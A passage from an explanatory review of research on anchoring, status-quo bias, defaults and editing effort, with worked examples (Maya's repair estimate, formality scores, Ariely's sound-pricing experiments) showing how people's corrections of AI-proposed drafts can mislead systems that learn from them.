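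Röseler, Incerti and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current model, in which people move in one direction from the starting value and stop when they run out of time or effort. They still favour an adjustment model, perhaps one in which people move back and forth. This fits the data, but time pressure is an imperfect test because people in a hurry might take the same steps faster. In the city study, everyone had to click during the last two seconds, so the real difference in pressure may have been small. The two-choice study also fell 40 people short of its target.

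The results also don't rule out the findings of Lieder and colleagues, who paid people for good predictions and let them choose how long to think. By contrast, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues imposed deadlines and didn't reward accuracy. Extra time may help only people who have a reason to use it. If a developer removes a countdown or gives reviewers more time, the reviewers' corrections will therefore probably still stay close to the draft.

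The reversal in the city study also matters because many AI tools show a proposed score as a mark on a slider. If people overshoot, γ is negative, and a system built on the assumption that they stopped short will move its estimate of their preference the wrong way. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran a further experiment to find the cause, but the results were inconclusive.

### Changed memories and changed scales

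Two other explanations don't involve adjustment. Strack and Mussweiler proposed one of them, that comparing a question with a starting value brings to mind facts that fit that value. As *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes it, people consider whether the value could be right, think of information that supports it, and still have that information in mind when they give their own answer. On this account, Tom reads the apology in the draft, wonders whether one is called for, and remembers that Priya has been waiting for the report since Monday.

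If so, hiding the draft before Tom starts writing would not give the developer an independent answer, because he would still have the reasons in mind. Bahník cites an experiment in which a comparison still affected people's estimates a week later. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues consider this theory falsified. Other researchers failed to replicate one of its main results, and later work found that starting values did not bring matching examples to mind. So the influence of a starting value can last, but selective memory may not be the reason.

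Frederick and Mochon proposed instead that a starting value changes how large other numbers seem. To someone who has just thought about 800 metres, 300 metres sounds short, so they will choose a higher number for the height of the Eiffel Tower even though their mental picture of it hasn't changed. Similarly, a teacher who sees a proposed essay mark of 90 may feel that 70 is harsh and give 78, without thinking any better of the essay. If they are right, a developer could avoid the problem by asking the teacher to compare two essays or describe one in words. The theory hardly applies to edits to an email, which involve no numerical scale.

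Bahník tested this idea with 512 people in Prague. A device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object was larger or smaller than that number of metres. They did this for 13 objects before estimating the size of any of them. If starting values only distort the scale for a moment, the 12 intervening questions should have removed the effect of each number. But raising an object's number from the lowest to the highest still increased estimates of its size by 234 metres, while the number shown for the previous object had no clear effect.

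This is good evidence that anchoring can happen without a distorted scale. It doesn't show that scales are never distorted, and Bahník accepts that the theory explains some of the effects one estimate has on the next. Participants may also have remembered each number and been swayed by it again when they gave their estimates.

None of these theories gives a developer a value of γ to put into a formula. Turner and Schley (2016) pointed out in *The anchor integration model* that earlier theories made only qualitative predictions, and they built a mathematical model to measure anchoring effects. But the model has to be fitted to data from each experiment.

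### Starting values that carry information

People may also stay close to a number because they think it is a clue to the answer. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a flight costs more than £400 probably has a reason for choosing that figure. Experimenters try to rule this out by using numbers that look random, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel.

If people treat starting values as information, random numbers should affect them less than informative ones. Schley and Weingarten found some support for this in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*. It covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high starting value with a low one. The average effect was large (Hedges' g = 0.825, 95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884) and remained large after extensive corrections for publication bias. Hedges' g is the difference between two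 group averages, measured in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that about 80% of people who saw a high number gave a higher answer than the average person who saw a low one.

Starting values had a weaker effect, or none, when they were random, when people merely happened to see them, or when they measured something other than the quantity being judged. The same was true when people had incentives or when researchers tried to reduce the bias. About 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular task.

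The meta-analysis compares different studies, and those that used random numbers may have differed from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied several of these conditions experimentally with 1,968 people. Starting values affected judgements less when they were less informative, when people received help in resisting them, and when people felt they knew more about the subject. The effect was stronger when the values were extreme or when people had a distracting mental task. Incentives made little or no difference. Maniadis and colleagues found the same in *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices and valuations. Paying annotators for accuracy is therefore not a dependable way to get independent judgements from them.

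AI proposals have few of the features that weaken anchoring. A proposed essay mark, for example, uses the same scale as the teacher's mark, concerns the same essay, and comes from a system that has processed the text. The teacher also has to look at the proposed mark. AI proposals could therefore influence corrections as strongly as anchors influence answers in a typical experiment, or more strongly, though most of the experimental evidence concerns numerical facts, not wording or taste.

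If an AI system's proposals are usually good, people have a reason to stay close to them, but the experiments with random numbers show that this can't be the whole explanation. Participants in Prague watched a machine generate each number and still gave it a weight of about 0.23, although a random number should get none.

### When the pull is justified

Whether a person has moved too little depends on how accurate the proposal is compared with the person's own judgement. Suppose Maya, a mechanic, thinks a repair will take 50 minutes, and her estimates are typically off by 10. A scheduling system proposes 90 minutes. If the two make unrelated errors that follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the best combined estimate:

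best answer = Maya's estimate + w × (proposal − Maya's estimate)

w = (1 ÷ s²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ m²)

Here m is Maya's typical error, s is the system's typical error, and w is the weight Maya should give the system's proposal. If the system is typically off by 20 minutes, w is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2, and Maya should answer 58. Suppose she actually answers 74, which means she gave the proposal a weight of 0.6.

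| System's typical error | Weight it deserves | Best answer | Maya's answer of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information (a random number) | 0 | 50 | 24 minutes too high |
| 20 minutes | 0.2 | 58 | 16 minutes too high |
| 8.2 minutes | 0.6 | 74 | Correct |
| 5 minutes | 0.8 | 82 | 8 minutes too low |

The same correction can show bias, good judgement or too little trust in the system. To tell which, a developer needs to know how accurate Maya and the system are on their own. The calculation also assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the system learned from mechanics who make the same mistakes as Maya, its agreement with her is weaker evidence that she is right.

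A sensible correction can still mislead the system that learns from it. Suppose the system's typical error is 8.2 minutes and Maya correctly answers 74. If the system treats her answer as an independent opinion and combines it with its own 90 in the same way, it gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 74, or about 84 minutes. This counts the system's estimate twice, because Maya had already used it to reach 74. To learn what she knew, the system needed her original estimate of 50.

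This kind of inference applies less to questions of taste. If Maya is choosing how formal her emails should be, the system has no better access to the answer than she does. She might still learn from its draft what her customers expect, or find a phrase in it that she had not thought of. But if she already knows what she likes, the proposal deserves almost no weight, and a γ of 0.6 is hard to defend as a use of evidence.

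### Measuring one person's susceptibility

A developer might hope to estimate γ for each user and correct more for those who are easily swayed. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined whether experiments can identify such people. They collected 41 studies, with 9,825 participants in all, in which each participant answered several anchoring questions. They then checked whether participants who stayed close to the starting value on one question also did so on others.

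The average correlation between questions was about 0.13, so how much a starting value sways someone on one question barely predicts how much the next one will sway them. A few studies found higher correlations, but often for reasons other than some people being more easily swayed. If every starting value is too high, people who habitually give high numbers look easily swayed because their answers are always close to the starting value. Röseler, Weber and colleagues therefore advise giving each person some starting values that are too high and some that are too low.

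An AI system may have hundreds of corrections from each user, and averaging them can make a weak measure more reliable. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.126 would give an acceptable reliability of 0.7 after about 17 questions. But the formula assumes that all the questions measure the same tendency, and the review gives little reason to believe they do.

Some experiments do give consistent scores for individuals. In these experiments, people make an estimate, see advice and then revise their estimate, as the pathology participants did in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Röseler, Weber and colleagues argue that such scores measure how much people favour outside advice over their own first estimate, which can itself act as an anchor. Someone who ignores all advice would get a low score but might still be strongly attached to their first estimate.

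## Do starting values change what people want?

Most of the anchoring experiments described so far asked about facts. The length of a river is the same whatever number people see first, so a starting value can change only their estimate of it. But a bottle of wine's worth to someone depends on that person, so a starting value might change the worth itself. Ariely and colleagues tested this in six experiments and concluded that people often have no settled price in mind when they first have to name one, even though their later answers look as if they did.

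### Wine, keyboards and social security numbers

In the first experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. They said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, a US government ID number. Then they stated the most they would pay for each product (their willingness to pay). Any student might have to buy one of the products based on these answers, so the students had a reason to answer seriously.

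| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The students with the highest numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest, so the overall level of the offers was arbitrary. But the two groups agreed about how the products compared. Students with low numbers valued the rare wine 36% more than the average one, and students with high numbers valued it 35% more. Over 95% of the class put the rare wine above the average one and the keyboard above the trackball.

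Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Suppose she is asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, a price set by the last two digits of her Social Security number. That price falls within her range, so she could answer either way. If she says yes, the prices she states afterward have to be consistent with that answer, so she has to offer at least $25 for the average wine and more than $25 for the rare one.

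### Pricing an unpleasant sound

Shoppers can guess at shop prices, and they may not know how much they will enjoy a wine. The next experiments avoided both problems by using a high-pitched scream played over headphones. The sound has no market price, and everyone heard a sample first.

In one of these experiments, 132 people heard 30 seconds of the sound. One group then said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, a second group answered the same question about 50 cents, and a third group got no question. Over nine rounds, everyone stated the lowest payment they would take to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds (their willingness to accept). In each round, a computer drew a random price. Anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and was paid the computer's price, so asking for more than their true minimum could only lose them a deal they wanted.

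The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. The 40-cent difference in the question therefore produced a difference of about 20 cents in the answers, a weight of 0.49. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. Within each group, people asked for more when the sound was longer.

People who saw no number asked for 44 cents, close to the 10-cent group's answer. The 50-cent group's average was above 50 cents, so their answers had not simply moved towards the number they had considered. The formula for γ doesn't fit this group, because it places every answer between the proposal and the preferred value. We can tell this only because the people who saw no number give us an estimate of the preferred value.

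Another experiment, with 90 students, multiplied the payments and durations by ten and used the first three digits of each student's social security number as a price in dollars and cents. Students with below-median numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and the rest asked for $5.76. The order of the sounds also mattered. Students who began with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78, and those who began with the 600-second sound asked for $5.16, only 37% more for a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted its prices sensibly as the duration changed. By the last round, the students who had begun with 600 seconds wanted $2.01 for 100 seconds. Those who had begun with 100 seconds wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, about $2 more than the other group had first asked for the same duration.

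Ariely and colleagues also tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. They played 44 students three different sounds and asked about 10 cents with the first, 50 with the second and 90 with the third, or the same amounts in reverse order.

| Sound | Rising questions (10, 50, 90 cents) | Falling questions (90, 50, 10 cents) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.5 cents | 72.8 cents | 39.3 cents |
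| Second | 43.5 cents | 63.2 cents | 19.7 cents |
| Third | 45.3 cents | 63.1 cents | 17.8 cents |

By the third sound, both groups had considered the same three amounts. If they had treated the amounts as information, the order should not have mattered and the gap should have disappeared. About half of it remained, and the group that had started high was still higher, even though it had just considered the lowest amount.

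### Did the number change how much people disliked the sound?

A higher price could mean that the sound had come to seem worse, or only that people attached a different number to the same dislike. After the experiment with the long sounds, the students ranked hearing five minutes of the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers made no detectable difference to how they ranked the noise. At the end of the experiment with three sounds, people chose between the first sound and having a finger painfully squeezed in a vice. Among those who had started with the low amount, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 44 people, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

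The effect also occurs when no money is involved. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and heard the sound. Half then said whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink or one minute of the sound, and the other half made the same choice with three minutes. Later, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of the sound to avoid a drink, while the three-minute group would put up with 162 seconds. A starting value can change how people trade one experience for another, at least when the opening question is about that same trade. Ariely and colleagues infer that people keep their choices consistent only within a narrow area. A student who has priced a wine at $25 will price a better wine higher, but may ignore that price when swapping the wine for something else.

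The evidence that a starting value changes what a person likes is weaker than the evidence that it changes how much they ask for. But the amount they asked for had consequences, because people in the 50-cent group listened to fewer sounds and earned less money.

### Consistent answers with an arbitrary baseline

Economists often check whether people have stable preferences by looking at how they respond to changes, such as whether they buy less when a price rises. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people who choose at random would pass this test. Suppose shoppers with £10 each spend a random share of it on apples. On average they will spend £5, which buys five apples at £1 each or two and a half at £2 each. They buy fewer apples on average when the price rises, even though they have no preference about how many to buy.

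The MIT students' responses were more orderly than random choice, but Ariely and colleagues argue that memory could account for this. Someone who remembers earlier answers and avoids contradicting them will be consistent, wherever the first answer came from. People also respond to differences mainly when they can see them. In research that Ariely and colleagues cite, people who priced both a small and a large quantity of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna distinguished between the quantities 2.5 times as strongly as people who priced only one.

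Corrections of AI output could follow the same pattern. Suppose two people would both choose a formality score of 50 if they wrote without a draft. The first draft one of them sees has a score of 90, and she corrects it to 74. The other starts from a draft at 10 and corrects it to 26. If each treats that decision as a precedent, and both want emails to their manager to be 10 points more formal than emails to colleagues, their later corrections will look like this:

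| | First draft | Emails to colleagues | Emails to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90 | 74 | 84 |
| Second person | 10 | 26 | 36 |

Each log is perfectly consistent and shows the correct difference between the two kinds of email, but the level is 24 points too high in one log and 24 points too low in the other.

This is worse for a learning system than the steady pull described earlier. With that pull, each correction fell short but still moved towards 50, so coactive learning slowed down without going wrong. Here, the first person will correct a draft at 60 up to 74, away from 50, and a system comparing the two versions would learn the wrong direction. Varying her drafts would not expose the problem, because she would return 74 whether the draft was at 60 or at 30. Her measured γ would be zero, and she would appear immune to anchoring. To detect the problem, the developer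 would have to give different people different first drafts and compare where they settle.

The example assumes that a first answer sets a very firm precedent. In the experiment with three sounds, the gap between the groups halved as soon as people considered another amount. Most of the sessions lasted only about 25 minutes, so they did not test whether a first answer still matters a week later. A person who writes emails every day also has many other precedents to draw on.

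### Attempts to repeat the results

Several teams have repeated these experiments, usually with smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis analysed answers from 344 people in four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants used a computer-generated random number from 0 to 99 instead of their social security number. In three of the experiments, they priced goods such as chocolates, a keyboard and a financial calculator, as buyers or as sellers. Only two of the 18 correlations between the random number and the price were statistically significant. Both were about 0.2, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. In the fourth experiment, people priced simple lotteries, such as an even chance of winning $100, and the number made no detectable difference.

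This design had a weakness, because participants copied down their own random numbers and could gain by misreporting them. One participant complained that others had cheated. In the lottery experiment, people who might sell a ticket at the random price had a reason to report a high number. Of the 108 participants, 34 reported 80 or more, when about 22 would be expected by chance. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most suspicious answers and reached the same conclusion.

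Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-round sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 20 cents after the 10-cent question and 25 cents after the 50-cent question, which is a weight of 0.14. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. It can't be compared exactly with the original experiment because the original data are lost. One of the original's published statistical tests also seems to include more people than the two groups could have contained.

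Maniadis and colleagues argue that a surprising result deserves caution even when it is statistically significant. With the usual 5% threshold,

chance that a finding is true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The prior is how likely the effect seemed before anyone tested it, and power is the chance that a study would detect a real effect. With a prior of 10% and a power of 80%, a significant result is 64% likely to be true. If ten teams test the same idea and we know only that at least one found a significant result, the likelihood drops to 22%. If we know that at least three did, it rises to 91%.

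*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also found anchoring effects. It reports three experiments in which students might have to buy the goods they priced. In the first, 116 students used either their social security digits or a number from a shuffled deck of cards. Each extra dollar in the number raised their offers by 19 cents on average, and the source of the number made no detectable difference. In the second, with 82 students, the increase was 23 cents, and whether the students thought they were in a class exercise or an experiment made no difference.

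In the third experiment, 216 students drew a different card for each product, so they had no single number to remember. The effect was 26 cents per dollar. Yoon and colleagues also asked roughly half of the students to recall what they had paid for similar products, but this did not measurably weaken the effect.

The largest single replication, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), found no clear effect of starting values on asking prices. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would take. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and people with low rolls asked for €5.79. Each extra euro on the dice raised the asking price by about 2 cents,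 with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents.

| Experiment | People | What they priced | Weight on the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 132 | Unpleasant sound | 0.49 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 116 | Unpleasant sound | 0.14 |
| Yoon and colleagues, three experiments | 116, 82 and 216 | Consumer goods | 0.19, 0.23 and 0.26 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Wine | 0.02 |

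The meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found an average correlation of 0.27 between the starting number and the price (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), which means the starting number accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, though a formal test for this was inconclusive, so the true average may be lower. Maniadis worked on both this meta-analysis and the replications in Los Angeles and Bologna, so the three are not fully independent.

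### What the result depends on

The size of the effect depends most clearly on whether the number seems meaningful. In the meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, the average correlation was 0.21 for random numbers, 0.28 for numbers given without explanation, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the product, such as a price another buyer had paid. Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed experiments with real stakes and found no effect when people could see that the number was random.

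The two reviews disagree about random numbers largely because they classify social security numbers differently. The 53-study review counts them as random. Ioannidis and colleagues call them questionable because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment thought their number was informative. They also call the cards used by Yoon and colleagues questionable, because they think the instructions left open a link between the card and the true price. But those instructions told students that the price would be "determined randomly". The Los Angeles instructions similarly said that a computer had generated the price randomly, and Ioannidis and colleagues count those numbers as uninformative. If they counted the cards as uninformative too, that category would no longer show a clean absence of any effect. It currently holds five results from two papers, one of them by Ioannidis and colleagues.

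Yoon and colleagues offer a different explanation for some of the failures. A starting price may have little influence if it is far outside the range that people would consider. In their first experiment, 91% of students would pay less than $25 for the chocolates, so $25 and $75 were both far too high. For the keyboard, $25 was near the bottom of the range and $75 near the top. Starting numbers had stronger effects on products like the keyboard, and the products in Los Angeles were more often like the chocolates. This accounts for only a small part of the difference between the studies, and it can't explain the result in Amsterdam, where the dice covered most of the prices people might reasonably ask for the wine.

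The evidence on whether familiarity weakens the effect is less clear. Ioannidis and colleagues found stronger effects for unfamiliar experiences than for ordinary goods, but only when the starting number might have seemed informative. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on lotteries to people's familiarity with risk, although few people are used to selling lottery tickets.

Real stakes do not remove the effect. The average correlation in the 53-study review was 0.31 when nobody's answers had consequences, 0.24 when some participants' answers did, and 0.16 when everyone's did, but stakes had no clear effect after the analysis adjusted for other differences between the studies. The average correlation was 0.27 for willingness to pay and 0.25 for willingness to accept. After the same adjustment, the effect was weaker for willingness to accept, although not clearly so in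 every version of the analysis.

Developers can take little reassurance from the Amsterdam result, because an AI system's proposal usually looks informative and falls within a plausible range. The result does suggest that people might correct a draft more freely if they knew that a feature of it, such as its length, had been chosen at random.

### Constructed or settled preferences?

Slovic and other psychologists hold that people often build a preference while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reprinted the paper by Ariely and colleagues in their collection *The Construction of Preference*. If a person already had a price in mind, a social security number should not triple it. Experiments without anchors also support this view. In one that Ariely and colleagues describe, people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring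 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while people who saw both preferred the second. Neither judgement is obviously the real preference. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), challenges the assumption that people know their own tastes.

Many economists accept that first answers can be erratic but expect preferences to settle as people gain experience. Fudenberg and colleagues set out this view, and their results with lotteries are among the best evidence for it. They also cite a field experiment in which starting values had no effect on what people would pay for peanuts and collectible sports cards. Maniadis and colleagues conclude that effects on prices are probably real but that it is too early to rebuild economic theory around them. Ioannidis and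 colleagues suggest that starting values may affect perception rather than preferences, because people mistake a meaningless number for a useful one. If so, someone who learned that the number was meaningless could go back to the price they had in mind.

Yoon and colleagues' results count against the economists' side, since a playing-card-style draw changed the prices students put on familiar products, even with money at stake. Recalling past purchases did not help, though recalling a price is a weak substitute for years of buying the product. The results also count against the stronger claims on the other side. If an extra dollar in the starting number adds about 20 cents to an offer, most of the offer comes from something else, which could well include a preference the person already had.

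Both sides have evidence from markets. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in groups to be paid to hear the sound. The three lowest bidders in each round heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents and 59 cents in groups that had first considered $1. Bids within each group grew more alike over the rounds, but the gap between the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not shrink.

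In Amsterdam, people traded their wine in markets of two or eight and then priced it again. The average distance between a person's price and their group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Ioannidis and colleagues take this as a sign that markets can reduce individual biases. It could equally show that people's preferences are still easy to influence, even for something as ordinary as wine, or that people used each other's offers to guess the shop price.

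In the Amsterdam market, each trader had rolled their own number, so any errors the dice caused would tend to cancel out. In the MIT market, everyone in a group had considered the same amount, and trading brought them closer to agreement without correcting the level they agreed on. People who all revise drafts from the same AI model are in much the same position as the MIT groups. If they also see each other's work, their corrections may grow more alike, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for a shared preference.

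## How much closeness comes from the status quo and the effort of editing?

The people who priced wine had to name a figure, whatever number they had just seen, but someone correcting a draft can leave it unchanged. Status-quo bias and the effort of editing both make this more likely, even when the draft has not affected the person's judgement.

### Choosing what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the students imagined inheriting money and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury securities and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, they inherited a sum to invest. In the other versions, a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments. They were told that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant.

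Across six questions of this kind, most options were more popular when they were the status quo than when another option was. Two equations summarise the results:

share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

The neutral share is the share of students who chose an option when no option was the status quo. If an option's neutral share is 50%, about 59% of students would choose it when it is the status quo, and 41% would choose it when another option is. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option with a neutral share of 10% would rise to 25%.

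The equations describe a group in which 17% of people keep whatever is there and the rest ignore it. A constant share like this would cancel out in the balance equation, so it would not harm a system that relies on that equation. But the effect varied widely between questions. In a choice between two academic jobs, 80% preferred the East Coast post when it was their current job, compared with 21% when the other post was. In a choice between a silver and a red car, 67% preferred silver when it was the status quo, compared with 62% when red was.

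The students had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless. The status quo option was always listed first, while the order varied in the neutral version, so its position may explain part of its advantage.

Another question used a numerical scale, so it is more like correcting a score. Each of 188 students, acting as water commissioner, decided how much water a town should get in a drought, knowing what the previous commissioner had allocated. When that figure was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, the average answers were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000. A difference of 200,000 in the starting figure therefore moved the average answer by 47,000, which gives the starting figure a weight of about 0.24. Some of that weight may be reasonable, since a previous commissioner's decision is evidence of what the town needs.

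### Staying put is not always a bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a typical year, but the other 97% could have liked the plan they had. To check, they compared long-standing employees with new employees of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had joined before 1980 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan, while 23% of recent joiners chose it. The other age groups showed similar gaps. Some long-standing employees may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

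When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan in 1985, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan. Apart from moves between the two Blue Cross plans, no plan gained or lost more than 60 people in any of the three years studied. Many employees were willing to change plans, but they chose the one closest to what they had.

Pensions gave a different result. University staff could change how they divided their contributions between bonds and shares every year at no cost, yet only 28% had ever done so. But new members of the same age mostly chose similar divisions, so most of this inertia did little to distort how contributions were divided. An unchanged draft is just as ambiguous, and the same comparison resolves it, by showing what similar people choose when they start without a draft.

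### How large are default effects?

A default is an option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points. The equivalent figure in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations is 17 points.

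The 58 results varied widely. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and probably weaker ones on environmental choices. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also found that defaults work, with larger effects on decisions about money than on those about health or the environment.

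Researchers disagree about how much of the average comes from journals' preference for positive results. Jachimowicz and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a method that looks for gaps in the spread of published results and adds the studies that seem to be missing. It added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80. The method assumes that results would be symmetrical if nothing were missing, which is doubtful when studies differ this much.

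A different correction points the other way. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies of "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The reanalysis averaged over several models of how results go missing. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimated average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.43. Using only the most precise result from each study gave 0.23. Neither analysis settled whether the average effect was zero. Maier and colleagues did not report a figure for defaults alone. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), a similar correction reduced the average effect of 11 environmental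 nudges from 0.35 to 0.17, and again left it unclear whether they worked.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that these low averages depend on the models' assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. Because 91% of the observed effects are positive and many are close to zero, the models centre the curve near zero, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. The same data could come from many weak nudges and a few strong ones, with few unpublished negative results. After its own correction, Replication Index puts the average of the positive results at 0.37. That figure leaves out the negative results, so it would be above zero even if nudges did nothing on average.

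Defaults probably influence choices, since many of the results are positive and some are large. But the 27-point figure comes from published studies and may be too high. It is also a poor forecast for any one AI tool, because the studies vary widely and concern choices like pensions and purchases rather than drafts.

### Why people keep what is already there

Loss aversion is the best-known explanation for status quo bias. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and they judge losses from where they are now. If Tom deletes the apology from his email to Priya, he may notice the politeness he loses more than the warmth he gains. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a pattern like this in a question about offices. Students wanted an average rent cut of 22% to move from a newer building to an older one, but would pay a premium equivalent to only 10% to move the other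 way, although the new landlord covered all the moving costs. However, the bias also appeared in questions that did not describe gains or losses, so the researchers concluded that loss aversion was not its only cause.

People may also read a default as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each default in their collection seemed to be endorsed, seemed to be the status quo, and saved effort. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to be endorsed or to be the status quo. In an experiment the researchers cite, defaults had weaker effects when people distrusted whoever had set them. Tom might keep the apology because he assumes the assistant knows the conventions of office email. If he is right, it is sensible to defer, but his correction then partly repeats the assistant's opinion.

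Keeping a default also lets people avoid a decision. Comparing health plans takes time, and people tend to feel worse about the same bad outcome if they switched plans than if they stayed. In a survey of pension members, only a third felt their original division had been an informed choice. Tom may leave the apology alone without asking himself whether he likes it.

The remaining explanation is the effort of switching. It can't explain the questionnaire results, because the questions ruled it out, but it clearly matters elsewhere. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports that making an option less convenient had an average effect of 0.67, though this is based on only five results, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.19. It also classes defaults as working through effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no link between a default's effect and the effort it saved,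 but the studies they collected seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Edits do vary in effort, since changing "Dear" to "Hi" takes a second, while reorganising a report can take an afternoon.

### Three kinds of editing cost

The formality example shows how effort alone can keep a correction close to the proposal. The person still prefers 50 and the system still proposes 90, but the proposal no longer influences the person's judgement. Their loss is the square of the distance between the final score and 50, so leaving 90 in place gives a loss of 1,600. The effort of editing adds to the loss, and they choose the score with the lowest total.

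Suppose making an edit adds 100 to the person's loss, however large the edit is. This might describe having to open a locked document or ask a colleague to reissue a form. Correcting 90 to 50 removes a loss of 1,600 and adds only 100, so the person makes the full correction. A proposal of 58 causes a loss of only 64, so they leave it. They leave any proposal within 10 points of 50 and correct all others to 50.

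If each point of change instead takes effort equivalent to a loss of 20, the person stops at 60. Moving from 61 to 60 reduces the loss by 21, from 121 to 100, but moving to 59 would reduce it by only 19, which is less than the effort required. A fixed effort per point is a reasonable model of retyping a text word by word.

In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) built the same kind of reluctance into a learning method. Their expert improves a solution in small steps, and takes a step only if it raises the solution's utility by at least κ (kappa). With one-point steps and κ at 20, the expert would also stop at 60. For the preference perceptron, they prove an upper limit on the average number of steps per task, and doubling κ halves that limit. For the other three algorithms they study, doubling κ cuts the limit to a quarter. A system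 that aims to reduce editing can therefore look better when editing is harder, even if its proposals are no closer to what the expert wants.

Finally, suppose the cost is 1.5 times the square of the change, so that large changes are disproportionately hard. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues assumed a cost of this shape for people pushing a robot. The person now minimises

(score − 50)² + 1.5 × (90 − score)²

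The total is lowest at 74, where the remaining loss is 576 and the effort of editing adds 384. Going all the way to 50 would bring the total to 2,400, which is higher than the total for leaving the answer at 90.

| Proposed score | Fixed cost of 100 | Cost of 20 per point | Cost of 1.5 × squared change | Anchoring, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
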